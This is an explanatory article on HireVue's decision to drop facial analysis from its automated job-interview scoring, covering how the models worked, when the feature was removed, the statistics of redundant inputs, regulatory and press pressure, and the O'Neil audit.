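# HireVue's 2021 decision to drop facial analysis from its hiring assessments

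## What did HireVue's facial analysis do, and when did it stop?

HireVue is a software company in Utah that sells employers a platform for recording job interviews and, optionally, scoring them by algorithm. In some assessments, software measured how the candidate's facial muscles moved during an answer and fed the measurements, together with data on the candidate's words and voice, to a statistical model that calculated the score. On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed facial analysis from its new assessments. It said that advances in language processing had made candidates' words more predictive, so facial analysis no longer added significant value. The company released the results of an outside audit of one of its assessments the same day.

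HireVue's main product is the asynchronous video interview, in which a candidate uses a phone or laptop to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, writes in *The latest leap in Hirevue's assessment technology* (2021) that the company used to ship webcams to candidates, before every device had a front-facing camera. All candidates for a role answer the same questions, and nobody asks a follow-up. Richard Landers, a psychologist who studies how employers select staff, audited the platform for HireVue. His executive summary (2020) calls the interview "highly structured", a format that improves consistency but that applicants may like less. By January 2021 the platform had hosted more than 18 million interviews for over 700 customers. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) reports more than 40 million interviews and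 over 1,100 customers.

HireVue later added automated scoring to its interview software as an optional service, which launched in 2014, according to Drew Harwell's Washington Post article *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019). Harwell found that by late 2019 more than 100 employers used the assessment service, while more than 700 had used the interview software. Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that only about 20% of customers used automated scoring and the rest had people review the videos (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021). A former HireVue executive later declared in a lawsuit that most customers did not use the assessments (*Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc*, US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2024).

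The two products are easy to confuse. The Post had to correct its article because Goldman Sachs had told the paper that it used the automated assessments, when it used only the video interviews. The fifth of customers that bought scoring included very large recruiters such as Unilever and Hilton, so the share of candidates scored may not have been a fifth. But Harwell reported a little over a million job seekers scored and nearly 12 million interviews, so most people who recorded a HireVue interview probably never had an algorithm score it or analyze their faces.

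### From recording to score

HireVue had two ways of getting the examples its assessment models learned from. For a custom model, built for one role at one employer, the examples came from people already in the job. Loren Larsen, then the chief technology officer, told Harwell that these workers, from high achievers to low, took the same assessment that candidates would later take. HireVue then matched their recordings to a benchmark of success, such as how well they had met sales quotas or how quickly they had resolved customers' calls.

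The company also sold pre-built models, which scored general competencies such as adaptability or willingness to learn. According to Landers, trained evaluators watched recorded answers and rated each one on a five-step scale from "Novice" to "Expert", and HireVue trained the model to predict their average rating. If no algorithm could predict the ratings for a question accurately enough, HireVue dropped the question for that competency. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), whose audit was released in January 2021, made the same distinction between the two kinds of product in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) and examined only the pre-built kind.

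In a custom model, for example, a smile would raise a candidate's score if workers who smiled in their own recordings also sold more. In a pre-built model, it would do so if evaluators tended to give smiling people higher marks, regardless of how those people later performed on the job.

The software then turned each recording into numbers. A standard assessment took about 30 minutes and contained half a dozen questions, and Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organisational psychologist, told Harwell that it could yield up to 500,000 data points. That is about 280 a second, which a program could reach by measuring a few dozen things several times a second, so the total is little guide to how many distinct facts about a person the model had.

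The data came from the candidate's words, voice and face, with the language inputs taken from the transcript. Speech inputs described how the candidate sounded, such as their tone or pauses (HireVue decided to drop these too in September 2021). The facial inputs were facial action units, which are coded movements of the facial muscles, such as a raised brow or a lifted lip corner. Zuloaga gave furrowing one's brow and smiling as examples in an interview with SHRM, the US association for human resources professionals. These units describe only movement, and any bearing they had on the score came from the next step, when HireVue fitted the model.

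Fitting a model means finding the combination of inputs that best reproduces the benchmark in the training examples. HireVue wrote in an undated statement on bias that it had tens of thousands of factors available when it designed a model, and that it kept only those that predicted performance in the job. ORCAA described how HireVue also tested for bias by checking each variable for correlation with race, gender and age, and leaving out those that correlated strongly with them but predicted little about the job.

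Mondragon told Harwell that facial action units "can make up 29 percent of a person's score", with words and voice making up the rest. This became the best-known number about the product, but the word "can" suggests it was an upper figure or an example, and models differed between customers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, filed a federal complaint against HireVue in November 2019. EPIC's *In re HireVue* attributes a range of 10% to 30% to the company. In its own statement, HireVue described facial expressions as "a very small percentage of the characteristics reviewed".

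These accounts can all be true, because the face's share of the characteristics can differ from its share of the score. If a model uses 1,000 inputs and 20 of them describe the face, the face supplies 2% of the inputs, but those 20 could still carry 29% of the weight. An input's weight also doesn't measure how much it adds to the model's accuracy. If people who choose warm words also tend to smile, a model may put weight on the smile that could be moved to the words with hardly any loss of accuracy. Zuloaga later put nonverbal data's share of predictive power at about 0.25% in most cases and 4% in roles with a lot of customer contact. Those figures describe what the data adds to accuracy, so they don't contradict the 29%.

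Once the model was fitted, HireVue's system used it to score new candidates. It produced a report on qualities such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", then placed each person in a high, medium or low tier by likelihood of success. Employers formally made the decision and could call in someone from the bottom tier. Several told Harwell that they mostly concentrated on the top tier, and Hilton's head of recruitment said recruiters rarely needed to look further. In the case that ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest, so a candidate could be advanced or rejected without anyone watching the video.

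Candidates did not learn their scores. Nicolette Vartuli, a student who applied for an investment banking job, told Harwell that she had smiled often and widely for the software. After she was rejected, she could not find out whether the smiling had helped, hurt or made no difference. Facial inputs also posed a problem for people who wear head or face coverings. ORCAA recorded a concern that the software would send a disproportionate number of them to human reviewers, and that nobody knew whether this would help or harm their chances.

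### Recognition, analysis and emotion

Much of the argument about HireVue was over what to call the technology. Facial recognition usually means identifying a person, or verifying their identity, from the face. Facial analysis means measuring the face's movements or expressions and using them as inputs to a score. Emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels from the face, voice or body. A system can do any one of these without the others. For example, a phone can unlock for its owner without detecting the owner's mood, and a hiring model can use a lifted lip corner in its score without labelling it as happiness.

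In an undated statement, HireVue denied using facial recognition. It said it did not track facial features to identify people, but that its assessments did use "expression recognition technology". EPIC called the denial deceptive, citing a broad definition from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, under which "facial recognition technology" includes software that analyses facial geometry to predict expression or emotions. Under that definition, HireVue's own description of its product made the denial false, even if the software had never identified anybody. The two sides largely agreed about what the software measured, but disagreed about which definition a company should use when it reassures job applicants.

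In a similar dispute, six Illinois residents sued HireVue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The company argued that the facial scans at issue were not "biometric identifiers". In 2024, Judge Jeremy Daniel ruled that the Act's definition includes "face geometry" and that the plaintiffs had alleged its collection, which was enough at that stage. He did not decide what the software had actually collected.

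HireVue's public accounts do not make clear whether its software recognised emotions. Harwell reported that the system used facial movements to determine how excited someone seemed about a task, or how they would behave around angry customers, and EPIC quoted HireVue as listing "emotions" among the data it collected. But a model that learns directly from sales figures does not need to classify a candidate as happy or angry first, so the company may have only described muscle movements as feelings. "Facial analysis" is the safer term because it describes what all sides accept the software did.

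### The dates of the removal

HireVue stopped including facial analysis in new assessments about ten months before it told the public. SHRM dates the end of the feature to March 2020. In its press release of 12 January 2021, HireVue gave the date as "early in 2020" and limited the removal to "all of its new assessments". Both dates fit the account of ORCAA, which carried out its audit in April and May 2020 and recorded that the phase-out had already begun. In *Industry leadership*, a blog post published the same day as the press release, Zuloaga (2021) placed the decision "earlier this year". That cannot be right, and the phrase probably survives from a draft written in 2020.

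Much of the coverage implied that HireVue had only just made the decision. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) said that HireVue "is killing off" the feature and that the software had analysed facial expressions "until now". On the day of the announcement, EPIC (2021) wrote that the company "will stop" relying on facial analysis. Kahn made the opposite mistake and dated the announcement to 2020, although the company's own 2021 release presents the change as that day's news. RecruitingDaily's *HCM Talent Technology Roundup Jan 22, 2021* (2021) correctly reported that HireVue had dropped facial analysis the year before and was only now announcing it.

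Reports that HireVue dropped facial analysis in January 2021 were partly right, because the company was removing it from older models more gradually. ORCAA noted in its report of 15 December 2020 that some models had included visual features, and that HireVue was removing them as each model came up for annual review. The report listed this work as "ongoing". A candidate assessed by an older model in the week of the announcement may therefore still have had facial movements counted in the score.

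No public source gives a date for when the last of those models lost its visual inputs. If HireVue built no new model with facial inputs after March 2020 and reviewed every existing one within a year, the work would have ended around March 2021. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on the stated schedule. ORCAA accepted the company's word on its progress without checking it, and the audit did not cover custom models, of which Parker told SHRM there were thousands.

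Zuloaga's post of 30 September 2021 leaves unclear whether HireVue had removed all facial inputs by then. Zuloaga wrote that HireVue's AI scored only what the candidate said and used no visual analysis, but also that "non-language inputs" were still being removed from older models at review. Some older models evidently still used speech inputs, so the first statement cannot have been true of every model in service, and "non-language inputs" could also cover facial inputs. In March 2022, HireVue (2022) stated categorically that its AI tools did not assess "any visual or audio aspects" of an interview. By the company's own account, then, the last facial inputs were removed at some point between mid-December 2020 and March 2022.

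The Illinois lawsuit might have clarified which interviews used facial analysis, but it ended before a trial could test HireVue's account. HireVue argued in 2022 that nine of the ten interviews at issue had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). The remaining plaintiffs dropped the case in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). Judge Daniel had refused to dismiss their latest complaint two months earlier.

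## Did facial analysis add too little to be worth keeping?

HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because better language processing had made it redundant. If a candidate's smile and warm words are evidence of the same trait, measuring the smile helps only while the software is poor at detecting warmth in the transcript.

Language software improved a great deal in the years before the decision. Older programs often just counted how many times each word occurred. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues point out in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* that such a program treats "hard" as the same word whether it means rigid or difficult. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, represents each word based on the words around it, so it can tell the two meanings apart.

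Kahn reported figures from Zuloaga that fit this explanation. Nonverbal data contributed 0.25% of predictive power in most cases and 4% in customer-facing roles. Zuloaga also told SHRM that "what people say and what their face does align closely" much of the time, except in certain customer-facing jobs, where HireVue had found a correlation between facial movements and performance. HireVue dropped facial analysis for those jobs too, partly because of people's concerns about bias, according to its chief executive.

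### How an input becomes redundant

Incremental validity is the predictive validity that a model gains from one more kind of input. For two inputs, there is a standard formula. Let *a* be the correlation between a language score and later job performance, *b* the correlation between a face score and performance, and *c* the correlation between the language score and the face score. The best linear combination of the two then has

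R² = (a² + b² − 2abc)/(1 − c²)

where R² is the share of the variation in performance that the model accounts for. Language alone accounts for a², so the face adds R² − a², which simplifies to (b − ac)²/(1 − c²). The product ac is the correlation with performance that the face would have purely because it tends to match the words. If b equals ac, the face adds nothing.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that b is 0.25 and c is 0.45. If language is a fairly weak predictor, with a at 0.30, it accounts for 0.090 of the variation by itself and about 0.107 together with the face, so the face adds about 0.017. If better software raises a to 0.50, language accounts for 0.250 by itself and about 0.251 with the face, so the face adds less than 0.001. The amount the face adds has fallen by about 95%, even though the face by itself predicts performance as well as it did before.

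This only works if words and faces overlap. If c were zero, the face would add b², or 0.0625, however good the language software became. HireVue's argument therefore depends on Zuloaga's remark about alignment as much as on the advances in language processing. Those advances might also have increased the overlap, since warmth that software detects in a transcript often shows in the face too. In the example, raising c to 0.50 as well would reduce what the face adds to zero.

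### Comparing 29% with 0.25%

The example also shows that an input's share of a model's weight can be much larger than the share of accuracy it adds. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, estimated each kind of input's share of a model by adding up its standardised regression weights, which measure how far the prediction moves when an input changes by a typical amount. By that method, the face in the example has about 38% of the weight when a is 0.30, but adds about 16% of the R². When a is 0.50, it has about 6% of the weight and adds 0.3% of the R².

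Mondragon's 29%, which Harwell reported, is the face's share of the weight, while Zuloaga's 0.25% is the share of the R² that the face adds. The two figures are still hard to reconcile as descriptions of the same model. With only two inputs, both could hold only if c, the correlation between the face and language scores, were about 0.985, which would make the face score almost a duplicate of the language score. For the 4% figure, c would need to be about 0.76, which is high but less extreme.

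Real models with thousands of inputs can behave differently. Leutner, Liff and colleagues (2021), in *HireVue's Assessment Science*, list ridge regression among the methods HireVue tries, and ridge regression tends to spread weight across overlapping inputs. But it seems more likely that the two numbers came from different models. Mondragon gave the 29% figure in 2019, and Zuloaga gave the 0.25% figure in 2021, after the language software had improved. HireVue has not published how it calculated either figure, so nobody outside the company can check them.

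Few employers would have noticed the loss if Zuloaga's figures are right. If "predictive power" means R² and the scores from a model with every input correlate at 0.50 with performance, removing 4% of that power would lower the correlation to 0.49, and removing 0.25% would lower it to 0.499.

In the white paper by Leutner and colleagues, words describing cognitive states accounted for 0.19% of the performance of one model with 13,335 features, but 7% of the gender differences in its scores. HireVue deleted those words, so it was willing to remove an input that small when it increased differences between groups. If HireVue measured the contribution of nonverbal data in the same way, all of that data together typically added about as much as this one category of words.

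### What HireVue's own evidence leaves open

Zuloaga wrote in January 2021 that the decision was based on HireVue research into "audio vs visual features", and linked to it. The press release from the same day also mentioned a published review of the findings. Neither gives a title or an author, and searches found no copy of the study, so its sample, the jobs it covered and the models it compared are unknown. HireVue's public evidence for its main claim consists of two percentages that Zuloaga gave to a journalist.

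It isn't clear whether "nonverbal" meant only the face. Tone and pauses are nonverbal too, and HireVue was still using them when Zuloaga spoke to Kahn. If the figures covered voice and face together, 0.25% is an upper limit on what the face usually added. But in that case the speech inputs also added almost nothing, and HireVue kept using them in new models for another eight months. That choice makes more sense if the figures covered only the face.

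It is also unclear from the figures what the models were predicting. Zuloaga's post refers to job performance, and an earlier, undated statement from HireVue said that its assessments predicted performance and not the opinion of hiring managers. That description fits the custom models but not the pre-built ones, which were trained to reproduce evaluators' ratings. Ratings are apparently easier to predict. Leutner and colleagues report correlations of 0.55 to 0.74 between interview scores and evaluators' ratings, but only 0.25 to 0.49 between scores and job-related outcomes. The highest of the latter, 0.49, came from a study of flight attendants that used "hiring outcomes" as its criterion, presumably meaning whether the airline hired them and not how well they did the job.

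The difference between predicting evaluators' ratings and predicting performance matters because a smile can sway ratings even if it has no bearing on performance. A small gain in predicting ratings would therefore be good evidence that the facial data was redundant, whereas a small gain in predicting performance could mean that the facial data never predicted performance well.

Richard Landers's audit for HireVue, completed in October 2020, does not settle whether facial analysis added too little to be worth keeping. He spent 18 hours in meetings and reviewing documents, collected 983 pages of material, and took the assessments as an applicant would. He reported that scores were reasonably stable when people took an assessment twice, with an average correlation of 0.72 across 181,610 assessments. HireVue gave him results from 20 validity studies, with a mean correlation of 0.47 between scores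 and outcomes such as job performance and turnover.

All these figures describe the overall interview score. The executive summary gives no separate results for face, voice and words, so it does not show how much accuracy a model lost without facial analysis. Landers also complained that HireVue had labelled the outcomes in the 20 studies but not described them in enough depth, and he warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he received.

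### Evidence from outside HireVue

*Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) is the closest outside test of HireVue's claim. The researchers recruited 733 people, mostly university students, to record answers to six questions for an imaginary team leader's job. Trained research assistants rated how hireable each person seemed in the recordings. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women with closely matched ratings. They trained separate models on words, on voice, and on facial expressions and body movement, plus a model that used all three.

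They also calculated what would happen if an employer picked the top 10%. The adverse impact ratio compares men's and women's selection rates by dividing the lower rate by the higher one. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

| Inputs | Correlation with human ratings | How much higher the correlation was for women than for men | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
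| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and body movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Adding voice and visual inputs to words raised the correlation by only 0.01, less than the typical variation between runs. It also pushed the adverse impact ratio below 0.8. When the researchers removed the inputs that revealed a person's gender, they kept about two-thirds of the language inputs and none of the visual ones.

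This supports HireVue's claim that the face added little, and the test was fairly generous to facial analysis because the people giving the ratings could see the candidates' faces. But it casts some doubt on the company's explanation that advances in language software had reduced the face's contribution. Booth and colleagues mainly used counts of words, short phrases and word categories as language inputs, not a model like BERT, and the visual inputs still added almost nothing. The face may have been a weak input even before those advances. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, told SHRM that nobody had ever independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of success in a job. HireVue has not published before-and-after figures that could show whether the face's contribution shrank as its language software improved.

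The experiment is a limited guide to HireVue's product. A sample of 524 people is small for a model learning from 250 visual measurements, and HireVue had far more recordings. The researchers also did not report a model that combined words and visual inputs without the voice. Most importantly, they were predicting opinions about fitness for a generic management job, so their results provide little evidence on whether smiling helps someone sell cosmetics or calm an angry passenger.

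Other evidence also mostly suggests that visual inputs are weak, although much of it is thin. Booth and colleagues cite an experiment on 36 people in which Chen and colleagues found facial emotions relatively unhelpful for assessing personality and hireability. They also note that most earlier work on automated interviews had used only one or two kinds of input. Some of it had left out words entirely, so it couldn't show whether facial data adds anything to language. *Nonverbal Behavior in Selection Interviews* (2024) used short clips from 70 mock interviews and found that broad impressions of the applicants were related to interview performance, but small individual cues were not. Facial action units are much closer to those small cues.

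Hickman and colleagues show how much the choice of outcome affects a model's apparent accuracy. They trained models to predict five personality traits from the words, voices and facial movements of 1,073 people in mock interviews. The models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with interviewers' ratings, but at only 0.12 with how the interviewees described themselves. Because the models used all three kinds of input together, the correlations don't show how much the face contributed. *AI-Augmented Recruitment Interviews*, a feasibility study, tested software that analyses only the face. The software agreed with a single expert observer 75% of the time, which does not establish that it can predict who will do a job well.

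### The reasons HireVue's scientists gave later

Liff and colleagues, most of whom worked at HireVue, give different reasons for leaving out facial data. One of the colleagues is Mondragon, the source of the 29% figure. Their paper describes 15 general-purpose models, one for each competency, that score only the transcript. They justify this by citing evidence that nonverbal inputs increase differences between groups, that some models using facial images work less well on people with darker skin, and that applicants may react badly if they know software is evaluating their faces. They do not give low incremental validity as a reason.

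These reasons are compatible with the one HireVue gave in 2021, since a tiny gain in accuracy gives a company little reason to tolerate bias and complaints. But they cannot all have influenced the original decision. Liff and colleagues cite Booth and colleagues for the differences between groups, and that paper was published in October 2021, about a year and a half after HireVue stopped building models with facial inputs. The evidence on darker skin dates from 2018, so HireVue could have known about it.

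The models that used only text had an average correlation of 0.66 with evaluators' ratings and 0.24 with performance measures at five organisations. The second figure is about half the average that Landers reported, but removing facial analysis didn't necessarily cause the difference. HireVue built these models to work across many jobs, while the older studies probably included custom models that it had trained to predict one outcome at one employer. Liff and colleagues showed that a text-only model can predict performance to some extent, but they didn't test whether facial inputs would have improved it.

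### Speech inputs

HireVue dropped speech inputs in September 2021 for the same reason. Zuloaga wrote that internal research had found they added little predictive value. The results from Booth and colleagues make this plausible. In their experiment, voice alone was a fairly good predictor, at 0.35, but adding both voice and visual inputs to words barely improved the predictions.

HireVue made several other changes in the same update. It adopted a transcription service with an error rate below 10%, when 20% to 25% had been standard a few years earlier. It also introduced a new method of reducing differences between groups and a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that it had trained further on job interviews. Zuloaga reported that the update improved the models' prediction of job-related competencies by almost 40% on average, the largest gain since HireVue began building assessments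 in 2014.

The 40% gain was measured against trained evaluators' competency scores, so it does not show that the models became 40% better at predicting job performance. HireVue also made the changes together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the language model and how much from better transcripts.

The gain also came about 18 months after HireVue had stopped including facial analysis in new models, so it cannot be the advance that justified that decision. It does make facial analysis less likely to add much if HireVue brought it back. If a 40% improvement applied to language in the invented example, a would rise from 0.30 to 0.42, and the amount added by facial analysis would fall from about 0.017 to about 0.005. By 2025, HireVue had 19 language models of this kind, each trained for a particular competency, and its interview scores still used only the transcript.

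## Did outside pressure bring the decision about?

Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, has said repeatedly that public concern was part of the reason for the decision. A company has little reason to remove a nearly redundant input unless people object to it. In the five months before HireVue stopped building facial inputs into new models, a newspaper quoted researchers who called the method unscientific, a privacy group complained to a federal regulator, and an Illinois law on AI video interviews took effect. There is no sign that a regulator or court ordered HireVue to drop the feature, and neither Illinois nor Maryland prohibited it outright.

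### The charge of pseudoscience

Harwell's investigation in the Washington Post brought the criticism to a wide audience in October 2019. "It's pseudoscience. It's a license to discriminate," said Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. Other researchers argued that the scores had no scientific basis and could penalise non-native speakers or visibly nervous people. Luke Stark, who studied emotion and AI at Microsoft, worried that a "charisma of numbers" would lead employers to trust the results too much.

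Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, called such criticism uninformed and said most AI researchers had a limited understanding of the psychology of work. Larsen also argued that human recruiters were the "ultimate black box" and rejected people for their shoes or how they had tucked in their shirts. That is a reasonable defence of standardised scoring, but not of facial analysis, because scoring only candidates' words also prevents their clothes from affecting the result.

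Harwell also spoke to about a dozen people who had taken the assessment, including some who got the job. They found it alienating and dehumanising to have to impress a computer. Several people said they had refused to do the interview. Refusals matter commercially because they shrink the pool of applicants that HireVue's customers pay to reach.

### EPIC's complaint

EPIC filed its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 6 November 2019, about two weeks after the Post's article first appeared. EPIC accused HireVue of both deceptive and unfair practices, which US consumer law treats separately.

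The deception claim concerned HireVue's denial that it used facial recognition. A company deceives consumers if it lacks a "reasonable basis" for what it tells them, and EPIC argued that HireVue had none because the FTC defines facial recognition broadly. But the denial was narrower than EPIC sometimes made it seem. The sentence EPIC quoted in its complaint ends with "for identity recognition purposes", which may qualify the whole denial. EPIC's web page about the case ends the quotation before those words.

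The unfairness claim was much broader. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. EPIC argued that candidates lost privacy and job opportunities, that they could not opt out or meaningfully challenge a score, and that employers had long been able to assess people in other ways. It added that HireVue had not shown its secret algorithms to be accurate, valid or free of unfair bias. However, EPIC overstated the scale. It wrote that 700 companies relied on the assessments, but most of them used only the interview software.

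Bloomberg Law reported that EPIC asked the FTC to halt the scoring until HireVue substantially changed its business practices, and to make the company publish its algorithm. Dropping facial analysis met neither demand. It removed the basis for the deception claim in new assessments, but the unfairness claim also covered the secret scoring of words and voices. Parker later told SHRM that publishing the algorithms would not help anyone, because customers used thousands of customised models that were not interchangeable. According to Kahn, HireVue maintained that it had done nothing illegal.

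An FTC spokeswoman confirmed that the agency had received the complaint and declined to comment further. EPIC's case page lists no response from the agency, and searches found no public investigation, settlement or order. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so it could have made inquiries that never became public.

### The Illinois and Maryland laws

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect on 1 January 2020. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *820 ILCS 42/5*, an employer filling a job in the state must, before the interview, tell applicants that AI may analyse their video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and obtain their consent. The version in Justia's *2020 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2020) also prohibits employers from using AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented. It limits who may see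 the videos and requires employers to delete a video within 30 days of an applicant's request.

The Act does not prohibit facial analysis, and HireVue supported the law. Before the governor signed it, the law firm Hunton noted in *Illinois seeks to impose restrictions on the use of artificial intelligence* that the bill contained no provision for enforcement or damages. The law may still have made facial analysis less attractive, because employers had to describe what the software evaluated. Applicants may object more when told that software will score their facial movements than when told it will score their answers. HireVue's scientists later cited applicants' likely reactions as one reason to leave out facial analysis.

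Maryland's 2020 law lets employers use a "facial recognition service" to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview only if the applicant signs a waiver, although Wired described the law as a ban. According to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Labor and Employment § 3-717*, the waiver must give the applicant's name and the interview date, and state that the applicant consents and whether they have read the waiver.

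Maryland's law may not have covered HireVue's software. The definition in Justia's *2020 Maryland Statutes* (2020) applies to technology that analyses facial features "and is used for recognition or persistent tracking of individuals". HireVue denied identifying people, although following a face through a long recording might count as persistent tracking. The FTC's definition does not require recognition or persistent tracking.

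The timing also rules out a legal duty under the Maryland law. Legislators introduced the bill on 7 February 2020, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Labor and Employment* (2020). It took effect on 1 October, according to Law and the Workplace's *Maryland employers get ready for a host of new employment laws* (2020). HireVue had stopped building facial inputs into new models about seven months earlier. HireVue could have anticipated the law, and Harwell's investigation had certainly reached Maryland's legislators by then. Their committee testimony includes a copy of the article printed on 3 March 2020.

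### Parker's account and the press release

In its press release of 12 January 2021, HireVue wrote that it had "proactively removed" facial analysis. It gave its research on language as the reason and did not mention any outcry. In a blog post the same day, Zuloaga also cited only the research and expressed hope that the decision would become an industry standard.

Parker told Wired that the feature "was adding some value" but "wasn't worth the concern". In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, he said the decision followed negative news coverage and an internal assessment that the benefit did not justify the concern. Speaking to Kahn, he weighed the feature's small "incremental value" against people's worries about bias. He told SHRM that the visual components had contributed less over time, until they were no longer worth the concern they caused.

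These statements are better evidence of motive than the press release, because a company gains little by admitting that bad press influenced a technical decision. They still partly serve Parker's interest, since they present the feature as useful but unpopular rather than ineffective.

Parker's account is also compatible with the research. If language software had reduced the benefit of facial analysis and the critics had made it more troublesome to keep, HireVue could have had good reason to drop it, even if neither change would have been enough alone. Pressure explains more of the decision for customer-facing jobs than for others, because nonverbal data added the most there, according to Zuloaga's figures.

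HireVue's treatment of voice data also suggests that pressure mattered. The company kept using speech inputs in new models for about 18 months longer than facial ones, although it eventually gave the same reason for dropping them. If low predictive value had been enough to prompt the decision, HireVue might have dropped both at once, especially since the research Zuloaga cited in January 2021 had compared audio and visual features. But voice data may have done better than facial data in that research, as it did in the experiment by Booth and colleagues.

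### What the timing supports

HireVue stopped using facial inputs in new models about four months after EPIC's complaint. Its research on those inputs apparently also came after the criticism, since Zuloaga dated it to "early this year" in a post that seems to have been drafted in 2020. The Post's article or the complaint may therefore have prompted HireVue to examine the feature.

But language models were improving quickly in the same period, which gave HireVue's data scientists their own reason to test whether they still needed facial analysis. The company had also been working on bias before the Post's investigation. In February 2019, it announced an expert advisory board whose first four members were a computer scientist known for work on algorithmic bias, a privacy lawyer, a management professor and Ben Taylor, HireVue's former chief data scientist (HireVue, 2019). HireVue consulted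 the board on a set of ethical principles, but no public source shows what the board advised about facial analysis.

HireVue showed little urgency in dropping facial analysis. It left facial inputs in existing models until their annual reviews and waited about ten months to announce the change, so for most of 2020 the decision did little for its reputation. There is no public evidence that the criticism had driven customers away, and Parker told Kahn in January 2021 that automated scoring was becoming more popular.

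Outside pressure most likely influenced the decision without forcing it. HireVue has not published the internal records that might show whether it would have dropped the feature without that pressure.

### How the critics differed

Critics welcomed the removal for different reasons, but some of their objections also applied to what HireVue kept. EPIC (2021) warned that the company would continue to analyse speech, intonation and behaviour, which posed similar privacy and discrimination risks. Parker told SHRM that the term "speech analysis" was a little misleading, because HireVue mainly transcribed answers and assessed their content, not accents or diction. This only partly answered the objection, since Zuloaga acknowledged in the same article that pauses and tone were small factors in the model, and said HireVue was reviewing them for bias.

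Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who studies AI governance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *We're using AI more and more for hiring* (2021) that facial analysis in interviews "goes far beyond the limits of what AI can do". If he is right, the feature never worked, so better language software did not make it obsolete. Zuloaga contradicts this, stating that facial movements correlated with performance in certain customer-facing roles, but HireVue has not published the data behind his statement.

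Merve Hickok, the AI ethics lecturer, told SHRM that facial expressions vary with culture, context and disability, and that candidates can fake them. Larsen had earlier told Harwell that HireVue trained its algorithms on facial data from people in many countries and cultures. That may help with cultural differences, but candidates can still fake their expressions. Hickok also rejected the assumption that intonation, word choice or word complexity has a credible causal link with success at work. This objection applies to much of the language analysis that HireVue kept.

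Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, welcomed hiring's move away from facial technology and argued that employers should not screen people on signals unrelated to job performance. She wanted strong regulation of hiring algorithms rather than an end to them, and agreed that a return to manual screening "would be ludicrous". Parker similarly argued that no employer could evaluate 1,000 interviews consistently by hand.

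### The O'Neil audit

In October 2019, HireVue declined to open its system to an independent audit, although Larsen told Harwell that the company was exploring the idea. ORCAA, the firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue the following spring. Parker later acknowledged that HireVue had sought outside evaluations partly to build trust, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really* (2022). The audit cannot have caused HireVue to drop facial analysis, because the company had begun phasing it out before ORCAA started work.

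ORCAA examined the pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, which combined recorded answers with psychometric games to score eight competencies. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and asked how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. It set out their concerns in a grid called an ethical matrix, and HireVue then planned steps to address the most pressing ones.

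ORCAA concluded that the assessments worked "as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It found that they accurately predicted the scores trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but did not test whether those scores predicted success at work. It called score gaps between demographic groups a key fairness risk, which HireVue addressed through its bias testing.

The audit also found that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to analyse, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue started scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. HireVue was still studying whether accents affected scores when ORCAA wrote its report.

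Facial analysis appears in the audit only as a concern people had raised. They worried about head and face coverings and that the analysis might make candidates uncomfortable. ORCAA did not report how accurate the facial inputs were or how they affected different groups, so a good fairness result in the audit is not evidence that facial analysis had been fair.

Critics objected to how HireVue presented the audit results. The press release called the audited assessment a "representative use case", whereas ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". SHRM repeated the word "representative" but added ORCAA's clarification that this was not a comprehensive audit of the company's algorithms. Zuloaga defended the choice in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), saying the case overlapped substantially with the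 assessments most candidates took.

HireVue also altered ORCAA's main finding when quoting it. In a report limited to one kind of assessment, ORCAA wrote, "The assessments work as advertised." The press release replaced "The" with "[HireVue]", and Zuloaga's post added the company's name without brackets. Read alone, the altered sentence seems to cover all of HireVue's assessments, although both texts state elsewhere that ORCAA audited an early-career assessment.

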